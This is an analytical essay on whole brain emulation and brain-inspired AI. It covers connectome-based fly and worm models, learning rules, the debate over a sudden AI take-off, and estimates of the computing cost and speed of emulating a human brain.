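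Andregg defends the word "upload" by arguing that there are different levels of uploading. He has a point, since Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, also rate brain models by degree. The fly model meets much of their minimum standard for an emulation, although it treats all neurons alike apart from whether they excite or inhibit. But they stress that meeting the minimum doesn't show how faithful a copy is. "Upload" suggests a faithful copy, which Eon doesn't claim to have made in its own technical account.

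A deeper problem with Wissner-Gross's mouse comparison is that Eon could make its fly walk because other researchers had already built software for walking. An emulation of a human engineer would have no ready-made software for engineering, so the brain model would have to produce that ability itself. Eon's demonstration didn't test whether a brain model can do that.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

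In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a fly's body the wrong brain, a model of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They fed the model signals from 148 sensors that track the position and movement of the fly's legs and body, assigning the signals to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. Although worms have no legs, the hybrid walked very realistically.

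Training changed only the network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, not the worm model. Eon says it set many of the links in its system by hand and used controllers trained in advance. In both cases, the ability to walk came from outside the connectome.

Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they didn't try one. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx*, whose reviews the journal eLife published with the paper in August 2026, asked for this test. They also questioned whether the hybrid was as meaningless as Brunton and colleagues claimed. Worms crawl and flies walk rhythmically, so the network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Getting a worm's connectome to guide a fly by sight might be much harder.

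The experiment shows that realistic walking is not enough to validate a brain model. The shuffling experiment by Shiu and colleagues is still good evidence that the fly's connectome is useful. Eon could run a similar test by shuffling the connections in its virtual fly and checking whether the fly still finds its food.

Models that put the worm's connectome in a simulated body have also progressed slowly. One of the most advanced is BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It links a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and environment and reproduces basic movements. However, its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any individual worm. Researchers first published the worm's wiring almost forty years earlier, but the wiring doesn't reveal how each neuron turns its inputs into an output.

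### Do small errors matter?

Optimists about emulation can argue that the worm is an unusually hard case. Many of its 300 neurons have a unique job, so a mistake about one can ruin a behaviour. Larger brains have many similar neurons, which could compensate for errors in one another. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* adds that artificial networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and that real brains evolved to cope with even more noise. If this is right, a rough copy of a large brain might work better than a rough copy of a worm's.

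This is a good argument when the errors are independent. Suppose a neuron adds up signals from 10,000 similar synapses, and the model gets the strength of each one wrong by about 50 percent, too high as often as too low. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.5 percent. But if the model makes every synapse 5 percent too strong, the errors don't cancel and the total is 5 percent too high.

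A missing chemical signal is more like the second kind of error, because it can affect a whole brain at once. Another commenter gives the example that a tiny dose of LSD changes how a person thinks and perceives without changing the brain's wiring. The reply was that researchers could catch an error this large by comparing a small group of model neurons with real ones in a dish. That would probably work for errors they know to look for, but it is less likely to catch a missing signal that matters only in rare situations, such as severe stress.

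### Why passive recordings leave models uncertain

A small example shows why recordings alone often fail to determine a model's parameters. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C. In every recording A and B fire together, and C responds with a strength of 6. Three models fit these recordings perfectly:

| | Effect of A on C | Effect of B on C | Response when both fire | Response when only A fires |
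|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 10 | −4 | 6 | 10 |

Recording for longer wouldn't help if A and B always fired together. The models' predictions would differ once the animal met a situation in which only A fired, so uncertain parameters can also make models fail in new situations. A connectome would rule out Model 1 if it showed a synapse from B to C, and Model 3 if it also showed that B was excitatory, but it wouldn't give the exact strengths of the synapses.

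An experimenter can settle the matter at once by switching on A alone. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to combine recordings with systematic perturbations to produce an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. The connectome would help by showing which pairs of neurons are worth testing.

Perturbation experiments get harder as brains get larger. A worm with 300 neurons has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, while a mouse with 70 million has about 5 quadrillion. Most of those pairs have no direct connection. Researchers could also test types of neuron instead of individual cells, but they would then have to assume that cells of the same type behave alike, which is the sort of assumption the experiments were supposed to check. In humans, the usual methods also require genetic engineering, so most of a human emulation's parameters would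 have to come from rules learned in animals or tissue.

Eve Marder's research on the small neural circuits that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters has shown that circuits with quite different parameters can produce nearly the same rhythm. An emulation may therefore not need the original's exact parameters, as long as it behaves correctly under all the conditions that matter. The finding also means that a correct rhythm does not prove the parameters are correct. Two circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may respond differently to heat or a drug.

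### What a predictor of mouse vision can do

The mouse vision predictor described earlier gives the clearest results on new situations. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts. One calculates what the mouse can see from the position of its eyes, and another processes its running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert it is. A large core then extracts visual features that help predict activity in any mouse. The last part combines these features to predict each neuron's response.

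The team trained the core on eight mice and then kept it fixed. For each of four new mice, they fitted only the smaller parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of recordings made while the mouse watched natural films. They scored each model by how well its predictions correlated with the recorded activity, corrected for noise so that a perfect model would score 1.

Models with the shared core passed a typical score of 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recordings, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than 60 minutes. A model with that score explains roughly 40 percent of the variation that a perfect model could, so even a good predictor leaves out much of what these neurons do.

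Wang and colleagues also tested the models on still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots, none of which were in the training data. The models with the shared core again did better. On the striped patches, they scored above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of film, while the others needed more than an hour. The model could also identify the angle of line that a neuron responds to most. For the most selective neurons, its estimate was typically within 4 degrees of the angle measured in the mouse.

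The settings the predictor learned for each neuron also contained some information about anatomy. From these settings, a simple classifier could tell which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 percent accuracy (chance was 25 percent) and which of 11 types it was with 32 percent accuracy (chance was 9 percent). This shows that a neuron's structure and function are related, which is encouraging for emulation. But emulating a brain from a scan would require inferring function from structure, the reverse of what the classifier did, and with far greater accuracy.

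The tests used new kinds of images, but the mouse always watched a screen with its head fixed in place, and it never had to find food, remember anything or make a choice. The model also covers only excitatory neurons in parts of the visual system. It needs the real mouse's running speed and pupil size as inputs, so it doesn't generate the animal's level of alertness.

### Predicting thought is not the same as thinking

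In a living mouse, other parts of the brain use the activity of the visual cortex to decide whether to run, freeze or investigate. The predictor outputs a list of expected responses, and nothing in the model uses them to make a decision. Adding more brain regions to the model wouldn't necessarily change this. Suppose researchers recorded the frontal cortex of people solving puzzles and trained a model to predict its activity. The model might learn that longer puzzles produce more activity, and predict that activity quite well, without being able to solve a puzzle.

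Such shortcuts have a limit, because a model might have to acquire some of the ability behind brain activity to predict it very accurately. If recordings were detailed enough to reveal the answer a person was about to give, a model could predict them perfectly on new puzzles only by working out the same answer. Human recordings are still far too coarse or sparse for that, so a model can predict them well while missing most of the reasoning.

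*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes to go further by building embodied digital twins. Researchers would train a model on brain activity and behaviour together, place it in a virtual body and then train it further in a virtual environment. Such a model would at least use its predictions to act. But if it had a skill after the extra training, it would be hard to tell whether the skill came from the brain data or from that training, as the worm-driven fly shows. The source might not matter to an AI developer who only wants a capable system, but the argument that copying a brain is a shortcut to its abilities depends on the skill coming from the brain data.

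### Why an emulation has to learn

The fly model and BAAIWorm both have fixed synapse strengths, and Eon Systems lists learning among the things its fly largely lacks. Such a model can still have short-term memory, because activity can keep circulating after a stimulus ends. But experience makes no lasting change to the model, so it responds to the hundredth shock as it did to the first.

Some synapses become stronger or weaker for a few seconds after a burst of spikes, while others change for hours or longer. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. In one well-known rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs also affect learning, so a rule based only on spike timing is probably incomplete.

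The rules by which synapses change are hard to measure because researchers can image synapses in full detail only in dead tissue, where nothing is changing. They can watch living neurons in a dish, but the neurons may behave differently there than in a brain.

Small mistakes in the update rules could also build up. Suppose an incorrect rule strengthens a group of synapses by an extra 1 percent each day. After 100 days they would be 2.7 times as strong as they should be. Real brains have processes that keep activity within a healthy range, and a good emulation would include them, but the rules for those processes could be wrong too. An emulation could therefore seem normal in an hour-long demonstration but become confused or very different from the original within months.

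A frozen emulation of a person might still be useful. Large language models also keep their settings fixed while people use them, and they manage long tasks partly by writing notes and reading them back. A frozen emulation of an engineer might do the same. But developers know how to retrain a language model to improve it, whereas nobody would know how to retrain an emulation without its update rules. Notes are also a poor substitute for the months of practice it takes to master a new field. Many frozen copies might complete a lot of short, familiar tasks, but they could hardly drive a take-off, because that would require them to keep learning from their own discoveries.

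The best reply is that researchers might need to measure the rules for how synapses change only once. What someone knows depends largely on their brain's wiring, which differs from person to person. How synapses change depends more on the types of cell and the molecules inside them, most of which people have in common. Researchers could stimulate many neurons of each type, record how their synapses change, and derive a set of rules that they could apply to any connectome. The mouse predictor is a loose parallel. Its core was trained on eight mice and worked well for others after a little adjustment, but the predictor has no rules for learning.

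Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to work out the update rules. If each one cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. The larger number is more likely if the rules depend on many combinations of cell type, chemical signals and recent activity. The rules might also need adjusting for each person's genetic differences. Still, most of the cost would come before the first emulation that could learn, and later ones could reuse the results. The update rules are therefore a strong reason to expect that first emulation to take a long time, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress after it.

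## Could studying brains reveal a better learning algorithm for AI?

To copy a brain, researchers need its wiring as well as its update rules. AI developers might need much less if brains learn by principles that can be written as ordinary computer code. A brain-like AI built on those principles might learn more than today's models from less data or computing power. There is some reason to think such principles exist, because a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words before adulthood, while a large language model trains on trillions.

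### Reproducing what a circuit does

The best-known advocate of this route is Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he discusses the circuit of about thirty neurons that drives a lobster's stomach. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades and still can't fully explain how it works, but it only produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes expects the same of other useful circuits in the brain, especially in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that handles most complex thought. Their mechanisms may be hopelessly complicated, but he thinks people can work out what the circuits do and write programs that do the same thing.

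He gives a similar example from electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary process to design a circuit of 37 logic gates. Some of its parts affected one another through electrical interference, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. An engineer who wanted the same output could ignore these quirks and build a conventional circuit.

Byrnes suggests that human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a tiny worm. Researchers know what human intelligence has to do, such as hold a conversation or invent a machine, whereas a quirk in a worm's neuron might be an accident or might help the worm in a situation that comes up once in five generations. If he is right, the slow progress on worms counts much more against emulation than against brain-like AI.

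The lobster example makes the task look easier than it is, because programmers already knew how to produce a rhythm. Nobody has a comparable method for learning a new science, and knowing the goal doesn't provide one. Byrnes calls his optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the human brain to take centuries.

### A learner and its teacher

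Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts nearly untrained and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution has largely fixed. It produces reflexes and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other signals that determine what it learns.

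This division makes it hard to explain why someone feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The feeling depends on the steering subsystem, but that subsystem has no concept of a colleague, and evolution couldn't have specified in advance which neurons would come to represent one.

Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, he proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a baby laugh when it detects mild danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as being tickled. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and keeps the connections that help it predict the laugh. As the child's understanding grows, the assessor learns to respond to jokes and awkward moments too. In this way, an old instinct can become attached to ideas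 that didn't exist when it evolved. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of such assessors.

### Marblestone's proposal

Adam Marblestone, a neurotechnology researcher, builds on this division in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He says modern AI has three ingredients: the design of the network, the rule it uses to learn from errors, and the cost functions, which define what counts as an error or a success. He thinks developers have largely mastered the network and the learning rule but have barely explored cost functions. He argues that evolution gave the brain many cost functions, each suited to something the animal has to learn.

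A computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012 shows how such signals could help. It learns from unlabelled pictures, starting with a simple built-in detector for events in which one thing makes another move. Whatever causes the movement is usually a hand, so the detector provides examples from which the model learns to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then use hands and faces to learn to tell where someone is looking. An infant that can follow its parent's gaze can attend to the same things, which helps it learn by imitation.

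Marblestone points to several kinds of data that could reveal the brain's own cost functions:

- Catalogues of cell types show where evolution has added specialised parts. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea of a general-purpose learner with an elaborate teacher. However, those regions also control functions such as breathing and body temperature, which may need specialised cells anyway.
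- A connectome shows where each training signal goes and what influences it. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations.
- Recordings show when the signals occur. In young songbirds, certain dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the song the bird is trying to copy. The error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. Wiring alone would not have revealed this.

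He also suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He thinks testing the theory would take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

Byrnes and Marblestone agree on much of the biology, but their views have different implications for take-off. Byrnes believes that human ability comes mainly from the neocortex's learning algorithm, and that the steering subsystem matters mostly for giving an AI decent motives. If so, one discovery could bring a large jump in AI capability. Marblestone argues that developers have already mastered learning and lack only good training signals. In that case, they could add those signals to existing models a few at a time, which would probably bring gradual gains. Marblestone is mainly interested in making AI safer.

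### The argument for a sudden take-off

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that a small group will discover a new kind of AI that goes from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He puts the discovery at probably 5 to 25 years away. The prediction depends on four claims:

1. Large language models will never reach superintelligence, so they won't get there first.
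2. The neocortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that people can rediscover.
3. The algorithm needs very little computing power.
4. Once it does anything impressive, it needs little further research to become superintelligent.

Byrnes's evidence for a simple algorithm is that the neocortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and that a genome of only 25,000 genes has to describe the brain along with the rest of the body. The same brain design has also produced farming, science and rockets. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this view of the cortex with an older one, in which the brain is a messy collection of specialised mechanisms and there is no single algorithm to find. The gene count understates how much information the genome holds, which is roughly 750 megabytes. One percent of that would fill about 2,500 pages of text. Byrnes accepts that even a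 short algorithm can be hard to discover, and compares it to the proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, which might be elegant but which people have failed to find for generations.

He guesses, based on his view of what the brain computes, that training will take about a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. The table compares this with another researcher's estimate, made in reply to him. The costs are scaled from the second researcher's figure of about $200,000 for a human lifetime's worth of computation at 2025 prices.

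| | Arithmetic operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $13 million |
| A human brain over a lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 |
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 |

Even if Byrnes's estimate were 100 times too low, the cost would be $1.3 million, which many companies could afford. He also suggests that one gaming graphics card might be enough. A critic replied that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and that storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of some 3,000 high-end gaming cards. A brain-like AI might not need to store a number for every synapse. If it did, large companies could still supply the hardware, but far fewer groups could build one.

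Byrnes's most important claim for the speed of take-off is that 0 to 30 person-years of further research would separate the first impressive system from superintelligence. Language models gain much of their ability by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work out how to reach human level. He expects that whatever got it that far would take it further, and compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. But a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself, while an AI studying a new disease would have to wait for experiments.

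Byrnes replies to sceptics that a gradual take-off needs an obstacle that holds AI below superintelligence for years but still lets it do impressive work, and he can't think of one. He concedes that there might be thousands of small obstacles instead, but dismisses this because he expects the core algorithm to be simple. His case for a sudden take-off depends heavily on that simplicity, which nobody can confirm until someone finds the algorithm. His argument doesn't require AI to improve itself, although he thinks that would shorten the process further.

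### How much have better algorithms helped so far?

The history of AI provides indirect evidence of how quickly brain-like AI would develop. It could approach its limits soon after its discovery if researchers quickly exhaust the improvements to new methods, but would probably develop more slowly if those improvements keep coming for decades.

One earlier study estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small models and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated that others they had not tested added less than another 10-fold. Their online summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, traces most of the total gain to innovations that help more as computing power grows.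 Developers got more out of these innovations simply by building bigger models.

Byrnes sees this as support for his view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026, he estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, other than the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), add up to perhaps a 10-fold gain. He takes this as a sign, though not strong evidence, that researchers quickly get close to a method's limits.

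Other ways of counting give much larger gains. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training, which Byrnes counts separately. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that he should include them, because a small model tuned with rewards can match a larger one that wasn't. Developers may have reached the limits of one kind of improvement to language models while still finding others.

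The findings about scale also create a problem for Byrnes. If the best ideas show their value only in large models, a small group with a few chips might discover one without recognizing its value. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the recent example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model with far less computing power than Meta used for a comparable one, but whose most effective innovations work best at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future. Byrnes can also reply that his algorithm would be so much better that even a small version would stand out.

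It is also uncertain how much better people are than AI at learning from little data. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) describes a program that outperformed people on a set of Atari games after about two hours of practice on each. This improvement came mainly from larger networks, with design changes that kept them from needing more practice, and didn't require a new theory of the brain. The games are simple, so the result may not extend to learning a profession.

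Some of the human advantage may come from what people already know. A newcomer to a video game recognises ladders, keys and enemies at once, while a program starts with only coloured pixels. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that even puzzles designed to be abstract favour people in this way. Others in the debate add that people do much worse when a game hides familiar cues, and that programs learn almost as fast as people when programmers build in basic ideas about objects and goals. If prior knowledge explains most of the gap, giving AI systems better starting knowledge would help more than a new learning algorithm. Some of that knowledge could come from innate training signals like the ones Marblestone wants to find, but language models already get a lot of it from text.

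### Would emulation research produce brain-like AI first?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that work towards emulation might instead lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design. An emulation is useful only when nearly all of it works, whereas an AI developer can use a single principle as soon as someone finds it. Byrnes also expects human-level AI to come before emulation. In the online discussion that KatjaGrace led, Christiano said emulation could come first if scanning and computing improved so much faster than neuroscience that someone could run an emulation without understanding it.

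If brain-like AI came before emulation, a take-off would be harder to predict. Emulation is such a large project that outsiders could watch the work move from flies to mice to people. But a learning principle could appear in a single paper, and anyone with suitable chips could try it within weeks. Christiano noted that even the builders of an AI might not realise how close it was to human level, because it is hard to tell what such a system is doing.

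Discoveries from brain research could make take-off more sudden or more gradual. If AI lacks a single key principle, finding it could cause the jump that Byrnes predicts, years before any emulation. A series of smaller discoveries would blend into ordinary AI progress. Other AI would then have some of an emulation's abilities by the time one worked, so the emulation would be less of a leap.

Much emulation research may also be poorly suited to finding a learning algorithm, because connectomes (maps of the brain's wiring) don't show how synapses change. It is more likely to incidentally reveal the training signals that interest Marblestone, since a connectome can show the routes those signals take.

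### The record of neuroscience in AI

The 2026 forum post that estimated the cost of scanning a human brain also sorted 20 major ideas in AI by how much neuroscience contributed to them.

| Influence of neuroscience | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Strong | Artificial neural networks (1958), convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak | Temporal-difference learning (1988), recurrent networks (1990), experience replay (1992), a simple on-off response for artificial neurons (2011), attention (2014) |
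| None | 13 ideas, including backpropagation (1986), the Transformer (2017), scaling laws (2020) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) |

Some of these ratings are debatable. In temporal-difference learning, a program learns from the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got. The post rates the brain's influence here as weak because the method came from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a similar signal in dopamine neurons only about a decade later. Marblestone gives the brain more credit. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program combined this kind of learning with the replay of stored experiences, and he describes it as partly an echo of how brains learn. Counting ideas equally also understates the importance of artificial neural networks, since most later ideas depend on them. But nothing after 2014 appears in the first two rows, and Marblestone agrees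 that by about 2020 many AI researchers had concluded that general methods with more data and computing power beat designs copied from the brain.

The forum post goes on to estimate how much a $100 million investment in emulation research would speed up AI. Let T be the number of years until human-level AI, f the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and S the yearly spending on relevant neuroscience. Over the whole period, neuroscience contributes f × T years of progress, and the investment makes up $100 million / (S × T) of the spending. Multiplying the two removes T:

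acceleration in years = f × $100 million / S

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3 percent is a judgement based on the list of ideas and on how small neuroscience budgets are compared with those of AI companies. The writer thinks zero is the most likely figure, but the 3 percent allows for some chance of a breakthrough.

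The spending figures are also uncertain. The calculation uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but elsewhere the post gives $2 billion to $4 billion for similar research and cites $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. With the central estimate of 3 percent, the answer would range from about 0.3 days at $4 billion a year to 2.2 days at $0.5 billion. It stays small because $100 million is a small part of the field's spending over many years. The calculation treats every dollar as equally useful, so the answer would be larger if emulation research were much more likely than other neuroscience to reveal how brains learn.

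A bigger problem is that the estimate averages two very different outcomes. In the breakthrough case, the writer assumes a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. At $1.5 billion a year, $100 million is about 0.7 percent of a decade's spending, so it buys roughly a 1-in-750 chance of that discovery. The average acceleration is 2.4 days, but the actual acceleration would be either zero or five years. A funder may reasonably care most about the average, but anyone worried about a sudden take-off should care more about the small chance of a breakthrough, and about how fast AI would improve afterwards, which the calculation leaves out.

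## How fast, and at what cost, could an emulated brain run?

An old argument for a fast take-off rests on signal speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry spikes at about 100 metres a second, while signals in an optical fibre travel at about 200 million metres a second. If thinking sped up to match, an emulation could think at least a million times faster than a person and live through a year in half a minute. The largest simulation of a human brain so far ran about a hundred times slower than a living brain, even though it used electronic signals.

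### Why signal speed does not set thinking speed

A brain's synapses all work at once. A computer has far fewer arithmetic circuits than a brain has synapses, so each circuit must handle many synapses in turn. A high-end AI chip has about 17,000 of these circuits. If 20,000 chips shared the roughly 170 trillion synapses of a human brain, each circuit would have to handle about 500,000 of them, however fast the wires were.

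Signals in a computer also have further to go. A spike that crosses 10 centimetres of brain at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds. A message that crosses 200 metres of cable in a data centre takes at least 1 microsecond, or 1/10,000 as long, and the switches along the way add more delay.

A simulation moves the brain forward in small steps of time. In each step the program updates the neurons and synapses, passes on any spikes and waits for the slowest chip to finish. The speed of the emulation is therefore:

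real-time factor = brain time covered by one step / clock time needed to compute it

Detailed models typically use steps of 100 microseconds, so a computer that needs 20 microseconds for each step has a real-time factor of 5. To reach a factor of a million, it would have to finish each step in 0.1 nanoseconds, in which light travels 3 centimetres. Spikes often take a millisecond or more to get from one neuron to another, so the chips might exchange them less often than every step. If they did so once per millisecond of brain time, light could travel 30 centimetres between exchanges, which is still far less than the size of any computer that could emulate a human brain.

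### From neurons and synapses to operations per second

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. The number an emulation needs depends on how many parts the brain has, how often the program updates them and how much work each update takes:

operations per second = steps per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

Zanichelli and colleagues work through two versions for the human brain. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five connected compartments, and the program tracks the ion channels that produce spikes in each. It also models short-term changes in synapses. With the costs in their data, the sum is:

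10,000 × (86 billion × 345 + 170 trillion × 8) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Synapses account for 98 percent of this. The simpler version uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in the fly model, which each need only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, compared with 3 × 10¹⁷ for the detailed neurons. Neither version includes neuromodulators or long-term learning.

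Nobody knows whether five compartments are too many or too few. The 2008 roadmap put the computing requirement at 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe it as radically uncertain. No foreseeable computer could run an emulation at the upper end of that range. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues simulated about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about ten days on one supercomputer node.

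Joe Carlsmith reached a much lower figure in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation, and arrived at a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about 14,000 times less than the detailed emulation would need, but Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, which would not have to work the way a brain does.

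Simple arithmetic shows where most of the gap comes from. Suppose each synapse receives one spike a second, and the program spends six operations on each spike:

170 trillion × 1 × 6 ≈ 10¹⁵ operations per second

The detailed emulation performs eight operations on each synapse, hardly more, but it does so 10,000 times a second whether or not a spike has arrived. Updating synapses only when necessary would remove most of the difference. The detailed neurons would still need 300 times Carlsmith's total, so reaching 10¹⁵ also requires much simpler neurons.

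Carlsmith can leave out the ion channels because he needs only some program that performs the tasks. Someone building an emulation has to show that the channels don't matter, or the copy may lack the original brain's abilities. Even with a computer capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, developers would still need a program that performs the tasks. They usually get such programs by training them, which takes far more computation than running them for an hour.

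### Memory and communication

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 forum post that also estimated the cost of scanning a human brain, is the most thorough public attempt to convert these numbers into hardware requirements. It estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that AI companies have bought in large numbers. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the appendix containing the calculation, but the steps are easy to check and most of them hold up.

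An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ needed for the detailed emulation would take 209,000 chips. The chip is much faster at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a language model does, but a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for an emulation to use the circuits that do this. Zanichelli and colleagues credit Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, with more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which would be more than enough for the emulation. But at the ordinary rate the cluster performs 6.7 × 10¹⁸, enough to run it at about half speed.

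Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the program reads all of them 10,000 times a second, the chips have to move 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so it would take 9 million of them. Arranging the data cleverly might reduce this to 900,000.

Event-driven simulation reduces the computation needed by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons in the cortex fire only about 1 to 5 times a second on average, so nearly all the updates in the original scheme occur when no spike has arrived. Between spikes, the state of a synapse fades along a known curve, so the program can calculate its current value when the next spike arrives. This takes about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 per second. At one spike a second, computation for synapses falls 800-fold, but the neurons still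 need constant updating, so the total falls only about 44-fold. The forum writer expects a 10- to 50-fold reduction in practice.

Idle synapses still need space in memory, because the program has to remember how strong each one is and where it leads. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips comes from this requirement:

| Assumption | Memory | H100s needed, at 80 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes per synapse, no long-term learning | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
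| With the extra data that learning requires | About 5 petabytes | About 60,000 |
| With most numbers stored at half the usual precision | 3.5 petabytes | About 40,000 |
| With the weakest synapses deleted | 1 to 2 petabytes | 10,000 to 20,000 |

The writer's central figure of 20,000 chips therefore assumes that the builders can discard about 40 percent of the remaining synapse data without spoiling the emulation. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation. The figure depends just as much on the number of synapses. It would be about 12,000 chips with the low estimate of 100 trillion synapses and about 120,000 with the high estimate of 1,000 trillion.

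In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons also estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 chips, and he warns that they would spend most of their time moving data. Newer chips would reduce the number. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 of them could store 2 petabytes, but each one costs more.

### How much faster than a person?

With 20,000 chips, each would have to simulate about 4.3 million neurons. Updating them takes an H100 about 11 microseconds per step. At five times real time, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for synapses and communication, but at ten times it can last only 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone take. The forum writer concludes that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. Adding chips would reduce the time spent on calculations but not the time chips take to exchange messages.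 At 100 times real time, each step would last 1 microsecond, about as long as a single exchange across the network.

Even a factor of 5 looks optimistic on the writer's own figures for memory traffic. At one spike a second, the synapses of a brain running in real time need about 11 petabytes of reading and writing per second. The chips could move 60 petabytes a second in ideal conditions, but spikes arrive at scattered addresses, so the writer expects only 10 to 30 percent of that rate, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. That is enough to run the brain at about 0.5 to 1.6 times real-time speed. Deleting 40 percent of the synapses would raise the upper figure to just under 3.

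Existing simulations are far slower. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the two largest.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamazaki's cerebellum model (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 1/578 |
| Fudan University's whole-brain model (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 1/65 to 1/119 |
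| Forum estimate for a detailed emulation | 86 billion | 170 trillion, before any deletion | 20,000 H100s | Up to 5 |

The Fudan team used simple neurons to simulate about five minutes of brain time. At 1/120 of normal speed, five minutes takes ten hours, and an eight-hour working day would take 40 days. Schons blames the slowness more on processors waiting for messages from one another than on arithmetic.

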